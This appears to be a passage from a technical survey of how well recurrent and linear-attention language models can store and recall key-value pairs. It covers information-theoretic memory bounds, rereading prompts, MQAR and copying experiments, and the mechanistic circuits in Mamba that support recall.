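The write rules differ in how well they use a matrix of a given size, but none makes it larger. Whatever the rule, a state with a fixed number of entries, each with a fixed number of bits, must fail at recall once the text is long enough. The crosstalk limits assume that the model reads its memory by multiplying a matrix by a query, but the proof of this failure does not.

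### A message sent through the state

The proof uses a game in which two people have copies of the same trained model and have agreed on n keys. The sender gets a random message, a list of n values from V candidates. She writes the n key-value pairs out as a text, runs the model over it, and gives the receiver only the model's final recurrent state. The receiver loads this state into his copy, enters the first key and notes the answer. He then reloads the same state and does the same for each remaining key. If the model recalls every pair, he now has the whole message.

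There are Vⁿ possible messages, and a state of B bits can take only 2^B forms. Two messages that produce the same state also produce the same answers, so the receiver must get at least one of them wrong. He can read every message correctly only if 2^B is at least Vⁿ, which means

B ≥ n log₂ V

For example, three pairs, each with four candidate values, make 64 possible messages, which require 6 bits. A 5-bit state has only 32 forms, so the receiver can recover at most half of the messages correctly. Each additional missing bit halves this limit, so with a state ten bits too small, the receiver can recover at most one message in 1,024.

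The slow weights cannot help, however many there are, because training fixed them before anyone chose the message. The game also works for any method of updating or reading the state, so the bound covers addition, the delta rule, forget gates, least squares and any rule invented later. For a least-squares memory, B includes the bits of the second matrix H, and for a model with several layers, B is the total across all layers.

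### Published versions

*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) applies this counting argument to copying. A model reads a random string of L tokens, each drawn from V possible tokens, and then has to output it. If the model's state holds B bits, the probability of at least one error is greater than 1 − 2^B/Vᴸ. A string of 300 random letters contains about 1,410 bits, so a model with a state of fewer than 1,409 bits fails on more than half of such strings. The theorem holds regardless of how many slow weights the model has or how long each update takes.

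Arora and colleagues proved in their 2024 paper on the recall-throughput tradeoff that any recurrent model needs Ω(N) bits of state to solve MQAR, where N is the sequence length. Ω(N) means at least some constant times N once N is large. Koren and colleagues also account for the vocabulary size V and allow a fixed rate of errors. They show that with a fixed number of bits per entry, the number of entries M must grow at least in proportion to n log V, which matches the growth of their average-case scaling law.

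Wen, Dang and Lyu (2024), in *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)*, prove that the limit also applies to tasks with a single short answer, including naming the token at a given position, associative recall, and deciding whether a token occurs more than a given number of times. If the number of bits in a recurrent model's state grows more slowly than the length of the text, the model fails at all of these tasks on long enough texts, while a transformer of constant size can solve them.

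The theorem holds even if the model uses chain of thought, writing out intermediate steps before it answers. In the game, the receiver can let his copy of the model write any number of steps. Each step depends only on the state, the query and the earlier steps, so none can restore a value that the state has lost.

The limit can also apply to tasks that do not obviously involve recall. In one of Wen and colleagues' examples, the model must determine whether a network of points and links is a tree, which means that exactly one path connects any two points. The sender encodes each bit of her message by linking a point to one of two hubs. The receiver then adds a link between two neighbouring points. If their bits differ, this link joins the two hubs' groups into a single tree. Otherwise, it closes a loop and leaves the groups separate. The receiver may choose any neighbouring pair, so the model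 has to remember the whole message to answer a yes-or-no question.

These bounds are the same for all models with the same number of bits of memory, so comparing their designs requires other proofs. For instance, Arora and colleagues prove that gated convolutions with fixed filters, the family that includes H3, need more layers for MQAR as the vocabulary grows, while attention needs only a constant number.

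### Precision, predictability and errors

With unlimited precision there would be no bound, because a single number could store 4, 3 and 8 as 0.438, and a longer list would only need more decimal places. The theorem in the recall-throughput paper therefore requires bounded entries, and Wen and colleagues let the bits per number grow only with the logarithm of the text's length. Computers store each entry in a fixed number of bits, usually 16 or 32.

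Linear attention uses far fewer bits than its memory can hold. At the threshold for the best possible matrix, n ln n = d²/2 with V = n, the stored pairs contain n log₂ n bits, or about 0.72 bits per matrix entry. A 16-bit entry can hold about 22 times as much, but multiplying the matrix by a query cannot reliably extract that much.

The game also assumes that the message is random, whereas real text is partly predictable. A value from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes 15 bits if every token is equally likely, but only 4 bits if the slow weights can narrow it to 16 equally likely candidates. The 1.3-billion-parameter DeltaNet has a perplexity of about 17 on Wikipedia text, which means an ideal memory using its predictions could store such prose in about 4 bits per word on average. The required memory would still grow with the text, but more slowly. Telephone numbers, codes and unfamiliar names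 are much harder to predict than the average word, and these are often what a reader needs to look up.

Tolerating errors reduces the required memory roughly in proportion to the error rate. A model that stores only half of the pairs can recall half of the answers with half of the bits. With 16,000 candidate values, the theoretical minimum is about 6 bits per pair for 50 per cent accuracy and 14 bits for perfect recall.

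In Jelassi and colleagues' theorem, a string counts as a failure if even one token is wrong. A state with half the bits needed to store a 300-letter string will almost never reproduce the whole string, but it could still hold half of the letters. As the length of a text exceeds the memory's capacity, accuracy per token can therefore decline gradually while accuracy on whole strings collapses.

### Asking first and reading twice

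In the game, the model reads the pairs once and sees the query only afterwards. If the query came first, the model would have to remember only the query and, once it found the matching pair, the answer. With 4,096 possible keys and 4,096 possible values, these would take 12 bits each, however many pairs the text contains.

*Just read twice* (Arora, Timalsina and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a long biography and a question about when Galileo moved to Florence. If the question comes first, the model needs to keep only one fact, but if it comes after the biography, any fact might matter. For prompts that put the document before the question, the paper proposes repeating the whole prompt, so that the state can already contain the question when the model reads the document again.

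The analysis uses a problem called set disjointness, in which a model reads a list A and then a list B, and must decide whether they share any elements. With one reading, the model must remember A, even if B has only one element. A second reading lets it remember whichever list is shorter. If B is shorter, the model remembers B from the first reading and compares A with it during the second. In a recall task, A roughly corresponds to the keys in the text and B to the queries.

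With p readings, the state needs at least about min(|A|, |B|)/p bits, where |A| and |B| are the lengths of the lists. The bound is divided by p because the two players now exchange a state several times, and each exchange can carry part of the information. *Just read twice* also constructs a linear attention model that solves the problem in two readings, using a feature map adapted to the two lists and memory proportional to the shorter list's length times the bits per element. With a fixed feature map, the guarantee is weaker because the memory grows with the square of the shorter list's length. Gated convolutions need memory proportional to the longer list's length even with repetition.

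A second reading therefore helps most when a long text comes with few questions. If the questions cover every key, both lists are equally long, so the model has no shorter one to remember. Rereading doesn't help with copying, because the model must still hold the entire string in memory when it starts to write.

The same paper tested the effect of order on small models that had to find the element shared by two lists of up to 1,024 tokens. Models that read from left to right were more accurate when the shorter list came first, and this difference tended to be larger for models with smaller states.

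Repeating the prompt raised the accuracy of 16 pretrained recurrent language models by an average of 11.0 percentage points across six tasks that involve finding information in a text. The table compares three models, each with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on the same 50 billion tokens. Based combines linear attention, using the Taylor feature map, with softmax attention over a short window.

| Average accuracy on six tasks, per cent | One reading | Two readings | Gain |
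|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 47.8 | 57.8 | 10.0 |
| Based | 40.3 | 51.8 | 11.5 |
| Mamba | 34.7 | 46.5 | 11.8 |

Repetition helped the transformer almost as much as the recurrent models, although the transformer keeps every key and value. Mamba's gap to the transformer narrowed only from 13.1 points to 11.3. Most of the improvement therefore cannot come from easing a shortage of memory. The transformer may benefit because it, too, processes the first copy of the document before reaching the question.

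The texts were also short, at most about 1,000 tokens in the single reading. With a vocabulary of 50,000, that is about 16,000 bits. One 64×64 matrix with 16-bit entries holds 65,536 bits, so the information bound did not force these models to discard anything. Seeing the question first can still help a model that has room for the facts, because it can write the relevant fact more strongly or keep other facts from interfering with it.

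Reading the prompt twice doubles a recurrent model's work, but the work still grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Arora and colleagues measured 11.9 times the throughput of an optimised softmax program on 32,000-token prompts. They also trained a model that lets each prompt token draw on both earlier and later tokens, which removes much of the dependence on order. With 1.3 billion parameters, it reached 96 per cent of a transformer's average quality on the same kind of task.

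A model can also avoid the bound by keeping the text outside its state. Wen and colleagues prove that a recurrent model can solve any problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time if it can use chain of thought and search its context for patterns. The search has to be flexible, because a tool that only returns the token after a given one cannot find, say, the token at position 500 if every second token is the same filler. Adding one transformer layer at the end of the model has the same effect as flexible search, because the layer keeps a cache of the text.

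### Why softmax attention obeys the same bound

A transformer can also play the game, with its key-value cache as the state. One head with 64-entry keys and values adds 128 numbers to the cache for each token, or 2,048 bits at 16 bits per number. A random token from a vocabulary of 32,000 contains about 15 bits. The cache therefore grows more than 100 times faster than the bound requires, so the bound never exceeds the cache's size, however long the text is.

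Jelassi and colleagues construct a two-layer transformer that copies random strings of length L with memory proportional to L, apart from logarithmic factors, and prove that no model can do it with much less memory. A transformer that keeps only its most recent 4,096 tokens has a state of limited size, so this lower bound applies to it as it does to linear attention.

### How far ordinary texts are from the limit

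Each layer of Lindqvist and Orvieto's language models has eight heads, each with a 128×128 matrix, for a total of 131,072 entries. At 16 bits per entry, the layer's state holds about 2.1 million bits. Suppose a text contains 4,096 pairs whose values come from half of a 32,000-token vocabulary. Each value takes about 14 bits, so all the values take about 57,000 bits, less than 3 per cent of the state. By this count, one layer could hold about 150,000 pairs.

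The models have 20 such layers and were trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens. Even if the tokens were random, a sequence would contain about 61,000 bits, so a single layer has enough bits to store it more than 30 times. A random text would have to be about 2.8 million tokens long to exceed the bits in all 20 layers combined.

Crosstalk sets in well before the memory reaches the information bound, so not all of these bits are usable. The rough best-match formula gives about 6,800 pairs for one of these layers, about a twentieth of what the bound permits. That is still more than most texts of 4,096 tokens could require, and a single layer trained only on recall retrieves thousands of pairs.

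Some of the papers that prove the bound also use it to explain results at short lengths, where it is weak. The recall-throughput paper treats its theorem as evidence that the trade-off it measured between state size and MQAR accuracy is fundamental. Its hardest test had 256 pairs with 4,096 candidate values, and storing the values for those pairs takes 3,072 bits, or 192 16-bit numbers. The theorem implies that some trade-off exists, but not that it should appear at the state sizes where the models began to fail.

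Wen and colleagues also cite the finding that Mamba models with 7 billion parameters perform poorly at looking up numbers in a telephone book of about 1,000 tokens. Even with a vocabulary of 250,000, such a text contains at most about 18,000 bits, which would fit in one 64×64 matrix with 16-bit entries. Jelassi and colleagues, more cautiously, calculate that 1,000 numbers of 32 bits could store at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, and warn that a model with enough memory may still not learn to use it.

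The theorem proves that every fixed-size memory eventually fails, and that doubling the number of bits at most doubles the length at which failure becomes unavoidable. The theorem alone does not explain why a model loses a name within a few thousand tokens. At that length, the more likely causes are crosstalk and slow weights that have not learned to use the available space.

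## Recall experiments on small models

To find out how much crosstalk and training limit recall, researchers train small models only on recall and set the number of pairs and the size of the matrix.

### The capacity test of 2021

*Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* tested memories on lists of 20 to 600 key-value pairs, in steps of 20. Each list contained every key and every value exactly once, followed by the query. Keys had 64 entries before any feature map. Values were fixed one-hot vectors, and training minimised half the squared distance between the read-out and the correct value vector. Training stopped when this error fell below 0.001 or no longer improved.

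Linear attention, whose matrix had 64 columns, began to make errors at about 60 pairs. The DPFP feature map expanded the keys to 128, 256 or 384 entries, and errors appeared as the number of pairs approached the expanded size. Random features never brought the error to zero. Softmax attention did best, but it had difficulty converging fully with more than 500 keys. The likely cause is a difficulty in training, since its cache keeps every pair and its read-out can separate thousands of 64-entry keys.

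The limit near 64 is the limit for exact read-out. With 64 columns, the read-outs for n queries span at most 64 dimensions, so the average error cannot fall below ½(1 − 64/n). For 80 pairs, this minimum is 0.1, which is a hundred times the error at which training stopped.

Picking the largest entry in each read-out would answer all 600 queries correctly, even though the squared error is large. With these value vectors, the read-out for k_i has one entry per stored value, and the entry for v_j equals the overlap k_jᵀ k_i. If all keys have length 1 and no two are the same, the largest entry always belongs to the right value. The matrix also has one row per value, so it grows from 1,280 entries at 20 pairs to 38,400 at 600. The experiment confirms the exact limit, but it doesn't measure how many pairs a matrix of a given size can recall by best match.

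### Wider vectors and larger states

MQAR, introduced in 2023, measures recall by the number of correct answers. Arora and colleagues used it in *Zoology* and found that gated convolutions such as H3 need wider vectors as sequences get longer, while attention can solve the task at a width that does not depend on length.

Width is a poor measure of memory, however, because widening the vectors enlarges the state, adds slow weights and reduces the overlap between tokens all at once. The fixed filters of gated convolutions also cause errors mostly unrelated to storage. According to Arora and colleagues, trained models seemed to find approximate solutions that covered only some of the distances between a key and its query. Adding an operation that depends on the input, such as a filter that shifts the sequence according to where token pairs recur, was enough to solve MQAR.

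In 2024, Arora and colleagues plotted recall against the size of the state in bytes. They compared softmax attention, sliding-window attention, Mamba, H3, Hyena (another gated convolution), and their own model, Based. For each design, they trained several versions with different state sizes, for instance by changing the width of the window. They trained the models on sequences of 256 tokens with 4 to 64 pairs and tested them on sequences of 1,024 tokens with 4 to 256 pairs.

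Within each design, a larger state almost always improved recall. At equal state size, Based recalled more than Mamba, which was the best of the earlier designs with a small state, and H3 and Hyena recalled much less. Linear attention on its own recalled poorly. Arora and colleagues suspected that it was too imprecise to compare neighbouring tokens and move information from one to the next. Based used a softmax window of 64 tokens to do this, and reached 90.8 per cent of full attention's recall accuracy.

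These curves show that state size matters, but they can't be used to determine how many pairs a model can store. The hardest test lists were four times as long as any in training, so a model could fail on them because it had not learned to handle long lists, even if its matrix had room for all the pairs.

In the same year, Jelassi and colleagues compared transformers and recurrent models on copying in *Repeat After Me*. The transformers needed less training to learn to copy random strings and did better on strings longer than those they had trained on. These findings concern learning and generalisation, and don't measure how much a recurrent state can hold after a model has trained on the task for as long as it needs.

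### How many pairs per matrix entry

Lindqvist and Orvieto designed their experiments to measure that. They compared six versions of linear attention within the same surrounding layer, which included a short convolution four tokens wide. They trained each model on 100,000 sequences for 128 epochs, and the training and test lists had the same length. As in *Zoology*, the vocabulary had 8,192 tokens, so V = 4,096.

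The basic model had four heads with 16×16 matrices, or M = 1,024 entries in total. Softmax attention solved every setting. The number of pairs the linear versions retrieved approached 32, regardless of the write rule. Plain linear attention and DeltaNet did best on the harder lists.

Here the number of pairs "retrieved" is the number of pairs in the list times the share of queries answered correctly. For example, a layer that retrieves 32 pairs may have answered half the queries correctly on a list of 64. Accuracy declined smoothly as lists grew, as expected if crosstalk increases gradually.

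Lindqvist and Orvieto then repeated the test for plain linear attention and DeltaNet with M = 256 and M = 4,096, scaling the lists in proportion. The number of pairs retrieved stayed close to M/32. To separate the effect of the memory from that of the rest of the model, they also held M fixed in plain linear attention and varied the number of parameters (0.27 to 4.4 million), the vector length (32 to 512 entries), the number of heads (1 to 16) and the ratio of key length to value length (1/4 to 4). Most versions still retrieved about M/32 pairs. The largest deviations came from narrow models with the largest memory and from some models that had few heads and whose keys and values differed in length.

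This is stronger evidence than the earlier curves that recall depends on memory size, because a model with 16 times as many parameters but a matrix of the same size recalled about as much. With a vocabulary of 32,768, the number fell to M/36.

### Comparison with the crosstalk estimate

The best-match estimate from the theory of crosstalk, M/(2 ln V), is the list length at which a typical query has an even chance of success. For V = 4,096, this length is M/16.6. A model answers half of the queries correctly at that length, so it retrieves about M/33 pairs, very close to the M/32 that Lindqvist and Orvieto found.

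The agreement holds for other list lengths as well. Koren and colleagues' simple formula for the probability of a correct answer gives these values for M = 1,024 and V = 4,096:

| Pairs in the list | Predicted accuracy, per cent | Predicted number retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 94 | 30 |
| 48 | 71 | 34 |
| 64 | 47 | 30 |
| 128 | 11 | 14 |

The number of pairs retrieved stays almost constant for lists of 32 to 64 pairs, because longer lists contain more pairs but also cause more crosstalk. Within that range, a single ratio such as M/32 describes the results well. For much longer lists, the formula predicts that the number will fall.

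The effect of vocabulary size also fits the formula. If half of the larger vocabulary also serves as values, V rises to 16,384, and half the estimate becomes M/39, slightly below the observed M/36. The formula treats keys and values as random vectors, so this match suggests that the trained vectors are only about as good as random ones for this purpose.

These models can exceed the 2021 test's limit of one pair per key dimension because their best-match number depends equally on the rows and columns of a layer's matrices. The exact limit is the total number of columns. The best-match number, M/32, is the number of columns times d_v/32, so it exceeds the exact limit only if the values have more than 32 entries. The basic model has 64 columns and 16-entry values, so it retrieves 32 pairs, below its exact limit of 64. By the same rule, a single 64×64 head would retrieve about 128 pairs, twice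 its number of columns.

### A layer at language-model size

Lindqvist and Orvieto also used their ratio, M/36, to predict that one layer of their language models, with its 131,072 matrix entries, should retrieve about 3,600 pairs. They trained single layers of this size on recall, with lists that gradually grew to 4,096 pairs in a context of 16,000 tokens.

DeltaNet retrieved 3,442 pairs, or 84.0 per cent, and plain linear attention retrieved 3,018, or 73.7 per cent. The layer's eight matrices have 1,024 columns in total, so both results are about three times the exact limit. Both fall somewhat short of the 3,600 pairs that Lindqvist and Orvieto predicted, but they extrapolated that figure from matrices at least 32 times smaller.

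DeltaNet also recalled far more pairs than the earlier rough estimate for the delta rule. By that estimate, a 128×128 head with random keys and a write strength of 1 recalls only about its last 125 pairs, and eight heads would recall about 1,000 if each kept different pairs. The trained layer retrieved more than three times that number, so it must have learned to write more weakly, to make the listed keys overlap less, or both.

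At 14 bits per value, 3,442 pairs amount to about 0.37 bits per matrix entry. The best possible matrix can hold 0.72 bits per entry with random vectors, so a better write rule could at most roughly double the number of random pairs stored.

### Copying random tokens

Copying tests the same memory by having a layer read a list of random tokens, followed by a marker, and then reproduce the list. Lindqvist and Orvieto used teacher forcing, which means they gave the layer the correct preceding token at every step, even after a mistake. Each token then serves as the cue for the next, and one error doesn't disrupt the rest of the copy. Unlike in MQAR, they also kept the matrix fixed while the layer was answering.

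With 4,096 possible tokens and lists M/32 to M/16 tokens long, the small models copied about M/30 tokens correctly. The six versions differed by only about 6 per cent in how many tokens they retained, but they differed more in which ones. DeltaNet and its two gated successors copied the last 16 tokens 1.41 times as accurately as the first 16. For plain linear attention and gated linear attention, the ratio was 0.88, a slight advantage for early tokens.

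Larger differences appeared at language-model size, with 4,096 random tokens to copy from a vocabulary of 32,000.

| Model | Gates | Tokens copied correctly | Accuracy, per cent | Columns that lose half their content within one token, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | none | 3,743 | 91.4 | none |
| DeltaNet | none | 3,701 | 90.4 | none |
| Gated DeltaNet | one per head | 3,605 | 88.0 | 0 |
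| Linear attention with one gate | one per head | 3,428 | 83.7 | 0 |
| Gated linear attention | one per column | 2,738 | 66.8 | 30.7 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | one per column | 1,988 | 48.5 | 43.7 |

All six layers have matrices of the same size, but two did much worse, and the last column shows why. The best gate for copying is 1, because every token in the list will be needed. The models with one gate per head came very close to this. In Gated DeltaNet, the matrix's content would take more than a billion tokens to fade by half. When Lindqvist and Orvieto set these gates to exactly 1, accuracy didn't change.

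The models with a gate per column learned to keep nearly everything in most columns over 4,096 tokens and to erase almost everything in the others at each step. This left about 89 of the 128 columns in each head useful in gated linear attention, and about 72 in Kimi Delta Attention. If we count only those columns, gated linear attention copied one token per 33 entries and Kimi Delta Attention one per 37, compared with one per 35 for plain linear attention. The two gated models' poor results are therefore about what we would expect from smaller matrices that work normally.

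Switching on the erased columns after training, by setting all gates to 1, lowered accuracy from 66.8 to 58.4 per cent in gated linear attention and from 48.5 to 0.4 per cent in Kimi Delta Attention. The other slow weights had adapted to columns that hold only the current token. These measurements come from one training run per model, so the exact shares may vary, but they show that a model with enough memory for a task can train on that task alone and still leave much of the memory unused.

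### A test that linear attention failed at 16 pairs

*Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (Zhang, 2026) reports a much more pessimistic result. The paper mainly compares ways for a model to store intermediate reasoning steps, but it includes a recall experiment on the effect of state size. The models had four layers, vectors of 128 entries and a vocabulary of only 64 tokens. Each sequence contained 8, 16 or 24 pairs and four queries. Zhang varied a state dimension m, with the size of the memory proportional to m times 128.

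| Pairs | Gated, m = 8 | Gated, m = 32 | Gated, m = 128 | Plain linear attention, best m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 93 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| 16 | 42 | 89 | 99 | 11 |
| 24 | 20 | 80 | 96 | 9 |

The figures are mean accuracies in per cent over five training runs. Softmax attention scored at least 99.9 in every setting. The gated model improved as m increased, and it needed a larger m for longer lists. Plain linear attention did well with 8 pairs but almost completely failed with 16 and 24, whatever the value of m. Guessing among the listed values would score 6 per cent with 16 pairs and 4 per cent with 24, so the plain model learned little more than to guess among them.

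Zhang presents the sweep as evidence that recall depends on the size of the state. The trend is clear for the gated model, but a lack of capacity can't explain the scores. At m = 8, each layer has roughly 1,024 entries, as many as Lindqvist and Orvieto's basic model, which retrieved 32 pairs with 4,096 candidate values. Zhang's four-layer model recalled only 42 per cent of 16 pairs, or about 7, with at most 64 candidates. At m = 128, there are twice as many key dimensions as tokens in the vocabulary, so all keys could be orthogonal and read-out could be exact. Yet plain linear attention did no better than with the smallest matrices.

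The differences between training runs also suggest that something other than capacity limits recall. With 16 pairs and m = 16, the five gated models scored between 35 and 92 per cent, although their memories were the same size and only the random starting point and the order of the training data differed. Zhang attributes such variation to training and recommends that future work separate what a memory can hold from how reliably a model learns to use it.

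Several differences between the two set-ups could explain the disagreement.

| | Lindqvist and Orvieto | Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences seen in training | 12.8 million | 768,000 |
| Learning rates | several | one |
| Short convolution in plain linear attention | yes | not stated |
| Vocabulary | 8,192 or 32,768 | 64 |
| Sequence mixers in the model | one | four |

The vocabulary and the additional layers should both have made Zhang's task easier, the layers at least by adding memory capacity. The amount of training is a more plausible cause, since each of Lindqvist and Orvieto's models was trained on about 17 times as many sequences. A single learning rate may also have suited some models much better than others.

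The short convolution could matter even more. Zhang specifies one for the gated model but doesn't mention one for the plain model. Without it, the plain model would first have to learn to join each key to its value, which Arora and colleagues suspected linear attention does badly. But a missing convolution can't be the whole explanation, since the plain model matched keys with values in lists of eight. The lack of a gate is unlikely to be the cause, because plain linear attention learned faster than the gated versions in Lindqvist and Orvieto's tests.

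Training Zhang's plain model with a short convolution and then, separately, with more learning rates and more data could show why it failed at 16 pairs. Until someone runs these experiments, the failure is best read as a failure of one training procedure. Lindqvist and Orvieto's result is stronger evidence about capacity, because a model can retrieve 3,000 pairs only if its memory can hold them, but it may fail only because it has not learned to use that memory.

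### From random pairs to language

Lindqvist and Orvieto trained layers to copy real text from educational web pages. With vectors of 64 and 128 entries, the layers copied the pages more accurately than they copied random tokens from the same vocabulary of 32,000, and the amount they could copy still grew with the size of the memory. Skill at language modelling does not explain the better copying, because without an earlier copy to rely on, the layers predicted only 8.1 and 11.9 per cent of tokens correctly, compared with 21.4 and 25.7 per cent for models trained on ordinary prediction. A more likely reason is that text mostly uses a small part of the vocabulary, which leaves fewer serious competitors for each answer.

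A language model has to select which of thousands of tokens to store, whereas a layer trained to copy text needs every token, in order. The language model's matrices may also have to keep track of the topic, the speaker or an open bracket. The number of random pairs that fit into an otherwise empty matrix is therefore a rough upper limit on the capacity left for names and numbers.

MQAR also gives a misleading ranking of write rules. Each key has only one value in a sequence, so a model never benefits from overwriting or forgetting, and plain addition does well. In the 2021 rebinding test, where keys received new values, addition failed and the delta rule succeeded. Real documents contain both keys that keep one value and keys that get new ones, and neither test can show how often each occurs.

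The largest difference is what the training rewards. In MQAR, a model can lower its error only by recalling pairs, and Lindqvist and Orvieto trained their models on millions of these sequences. A language model can predict many tokens from grammar, general knowledge or the last few words, so it can improve for a long time without learning to look anything up.

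## Which parts of a trained model do the recalling

The outer product v_t k_tᵀ takes its key and value from the same position, but in text a key and its value are usually successive tokens, such as B followed by 3. Unless another part of the model first combines information from B and 3 at one position, the layer stores B under the key for B, and a query for B returns B. A model can therefore fail at recall even when its matrix has plenty of room.

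### Joining a key to its value

In a transformer, a previous-token head copies each token into the next position. When 3 follows B, this head adds a description of B to the vector for 3. The matching head in the next layer computes its key from the description of B and its value from the description of 3, so it returns 3 when B appears again.

A previous-token head needs to know which token came directly before, but the attention formula treats earlier tokens as an unordered set, so transformers add information about position. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Aryaman Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) found that without this information, a two-layer transformer's accuracy on single-query recall fell from 100 to 5.6 per cent. A one-layer transformer also failed, since it cannot do both steps.

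A short convolution lets a single recurrent layer do both. It replaces each entry of the vector with a weighted sum of that entry over the last few tokens, with weights fixed after training. With a width of two tokens, it can take some entries from the current token and others from the previous one. The convolution adds few slow weights and doesn't change the size of W_t.

### The circuit in Mamba

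Koren and colleagues worked out how a simplified Mamba layer recalls a value. In the sequence A 4 B 3 C 8 B, for example, the layer makes two copies of each token's vector. The convolution leaves one copy in place and shifts the other copy one position to the right, so the position of 3 holds the joined vector (B, 3). The layer then computes a key from the shifted half, B, and adds to W the outer product of the joined vector and this key.

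At the final B, the layer computes the query from the unshifted half, which describes the current token. The query matches the key stored at the position of 3, so the read-out is (B, 3) plus crosstalk. An output matrix discards the first half, and the model compares the rest with every token in the vocabulary and finds that 3 matches best.

The convolution also joins tokens that do not form a pair. At the position of C, for example, it produces the vector (3, C), and storing this would only add crosstalk. Trained layers learned weights that favour a key followed by a value over other combinations.

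This circuit is hard to identify from individual weights. Training can rotate the vectors in one matrix and undo the rotation in the next without changing any output, so two models with the same circuit can have very different weights. Koren and colleagues therefore examined two products of the matrices that such rotations do not change. One determines how strongly each stored pair matches each query, and the other determines what each stored pair adds to each candidate's score. A linear Mamba trained on MQAR showed the pattern expected from this circuit. Matching depended almost entirely on the stored previous token and the current query token, and the scores depended almost entirely on the stored current token.

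They also decoded the memory. The trained matrix looked like noise, but multiplying it on both sides by the model's input and output matrices produced a table with a row and a column for every token. Its large entries were at the key-value pairs listed in the sequence. Finally, they removed the convolution. A layer with only a linear memory and a convolution of width two recalled almost perfectly, but the same layer failed completely without the convolution.

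These tests are convincing for the simplified layer, which has no gates or nonlinear functions. The main evidence for the full Mamba layer is that its recall follows the same scaling curve, but another circuit of similar capacity might follow that curve too.

### Interventions at the key, the value and the query

Aryaman Arora and colleagues located recall in several model designs by corrupting the input and restoring the model's internal vectors one position at a time. They trained two-layer models on sequences of 32 key-value pairs followed by one query, with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. They replaced the relevant key with another token, which removed the information needed to answer. As the model processed this altered sequence, they swapped in the vector from a run on the original sequence at one position between the two layers. If the right answer became probable again, that position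 already held the missing information after the first layer.

Restoring the vector at the value works if the first layer has joined the key to its value and the second layer does the lookup. Restoring it at the query works if the first layer has already found the answer. The table gives the probability of the right answer for models with 256-entry vectors.

| Probability of the right answer, per cent | Original text | Key replaced | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
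|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 29.9 |

The transformer and Based use both layers for recall, while the other three finish it in the first. Mamba did slightly better with one layer (96.3 per cent of queries correct) than with two (91.3 per cent). Based and Mamba differ partly because Based puts its convolution and its linear attention in separate layers, while Mamba puts both in the same one.

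Aryaman Arora and colleagues looked inside Mamba's layer by making the same repair at the output of the convolution. They found that in nine of the ten models that had learned the task, the convolution carried information about the key forward to the next key instead of to the value. In the sequence A 4 B 3, this means that the layer stores A with 4 at the position of B. Mamba's usual convolution covers four tokens, so it can still reach both A and 4 from there. Koren and colleagues' circuit also uses the convolution to join the pair and the matrix to store it, but its convolution covers only two tokens, so it must store the pair one token earlier.

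Mamba models learned the task with convolutions of width two, three or four, but failed with no convolution or with a width of one, which cannot mix tokens.

The result was different when keys and values were not neighbours. Aryaman Arora and colleagues built a second task from an artificial grammar. Each sequence has a tree structure, and the model has to name the symbol directly above another in the tree. The distance between the two symbols varies, as it does between a verb and its subject. Mamba reached 93.4 per cent accuracy on this task without a convolution, and restoring the vector at the value now corrected the answer. Like a transformer, Mamba had learned to join the symbols in one layer and look them up in the next.

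However, the tree task is a less pure test of recall. It has only 20 symbols and a fixed grammar that makes some answers more likely than others, so the slow weights can store part of the solution. Even the transformer's accuracy fell from 95.6 to 68.1 per cent on query-answer pairs that were missing from the training data.

Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) studied retrieval in language models trained on ordinary text and described a similar division of labour between heads, which they call gather-and-aggregate. One head collects relevant information from a stretch of context, and another brings it to where the model uses it. Aryaman Arora and colleagues suggest that Mamba's two-layer solution to the tree task may explain such findings. If so, the single-layer circuit found with random pairs may be only part of how a recurrent language model recalls a name.

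### How much of the matrix a model uses

A model can have the parts it needs for recall and still use little of its memory. *Quantifying Memory Utilization with Effective State-Size* (Parnichkun, Tumma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure how much it uses. A layer's computation can be written as a matrix whose entry in row t and column j is the weight of token j in output t. For linear attention, this weight is k_jᵀ q_t. The block with rows from i onwards and columns before i shows what the layer carries forward from the tokens before i. The effective state size at i is the rank of this block, which is the number of linearly independent rows.

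For linear attention with 64-entry keys, the rank can be at most 64, the number of columns in W. If every key points in the same direction, the rank is 1, so the layer can distinguish its stored values no better than a memory with one column could. Working models rarely have an exact rank, so the measure also accounts for how evenly the block's strength is spread over independent directions. Four equally strong directions count as 4, while four directions with 97, 1, 1 and 1 per cent of the strength count as about 1.2.

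In models trained on MQAR, effective state size per stored pair predicted accuracy much better than available state size per pair did. This correlation alone doesn't show that using little of the state causes poor recall, since a model that learns to recall more pairs must use more of its state.

The measure separates two kinds of failure. In state saturation, a model uses nearly all of its memory and needs a larger one. In state collapse, the memory is large enough, but the model never learns to use much of it. With 128 pairs, plain linear attention did not collapse, but linear attention with forget gates did, whether the layer computed the gates from each token or kept them fixed after training.

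Parnichkun and colleagues traced the collapse to the gates, which erased too much old content. They added a training penalty that pushed the gates towards 1. Before this change, both gated models recalled less than plain linear attention, and afterwards both recalled more. This is better evidence of cause than the correlation, and it agrees with the copying experiments, in which gated layers erased columns that were still needed.

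Gates may also explain why Mamba depends so heavily on its convolution. When Parnichkun and colleagues stacked two of Mamba's memory layers without the convolution, accuracy on MQAR stayed near zero for every state size from 16 to 256. Two layers of gated linear attention, also without a convolution, learned the task and improved as the state grew.

The two designs start training with very different gates. In Mamba, column i of the memory initially keeps a fraction e^(−iΔ) of its content at each token, and the layer computes Δ from that token. If Δ is 0.1, column 1 keeps 90 per cent, column 16 keeps 20 per cent and column 64 keeps 0.2 per cent. Adding columns therefore adds almost no usable memory at this stage. Gated linear attention also failed when Parnichkun and colleagues gave it similar gates, and improved when they slowed the fading. Their result suggests that some recurrent layers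 need a convolution because of how their gates start, and that others can learn to join tokens without one.

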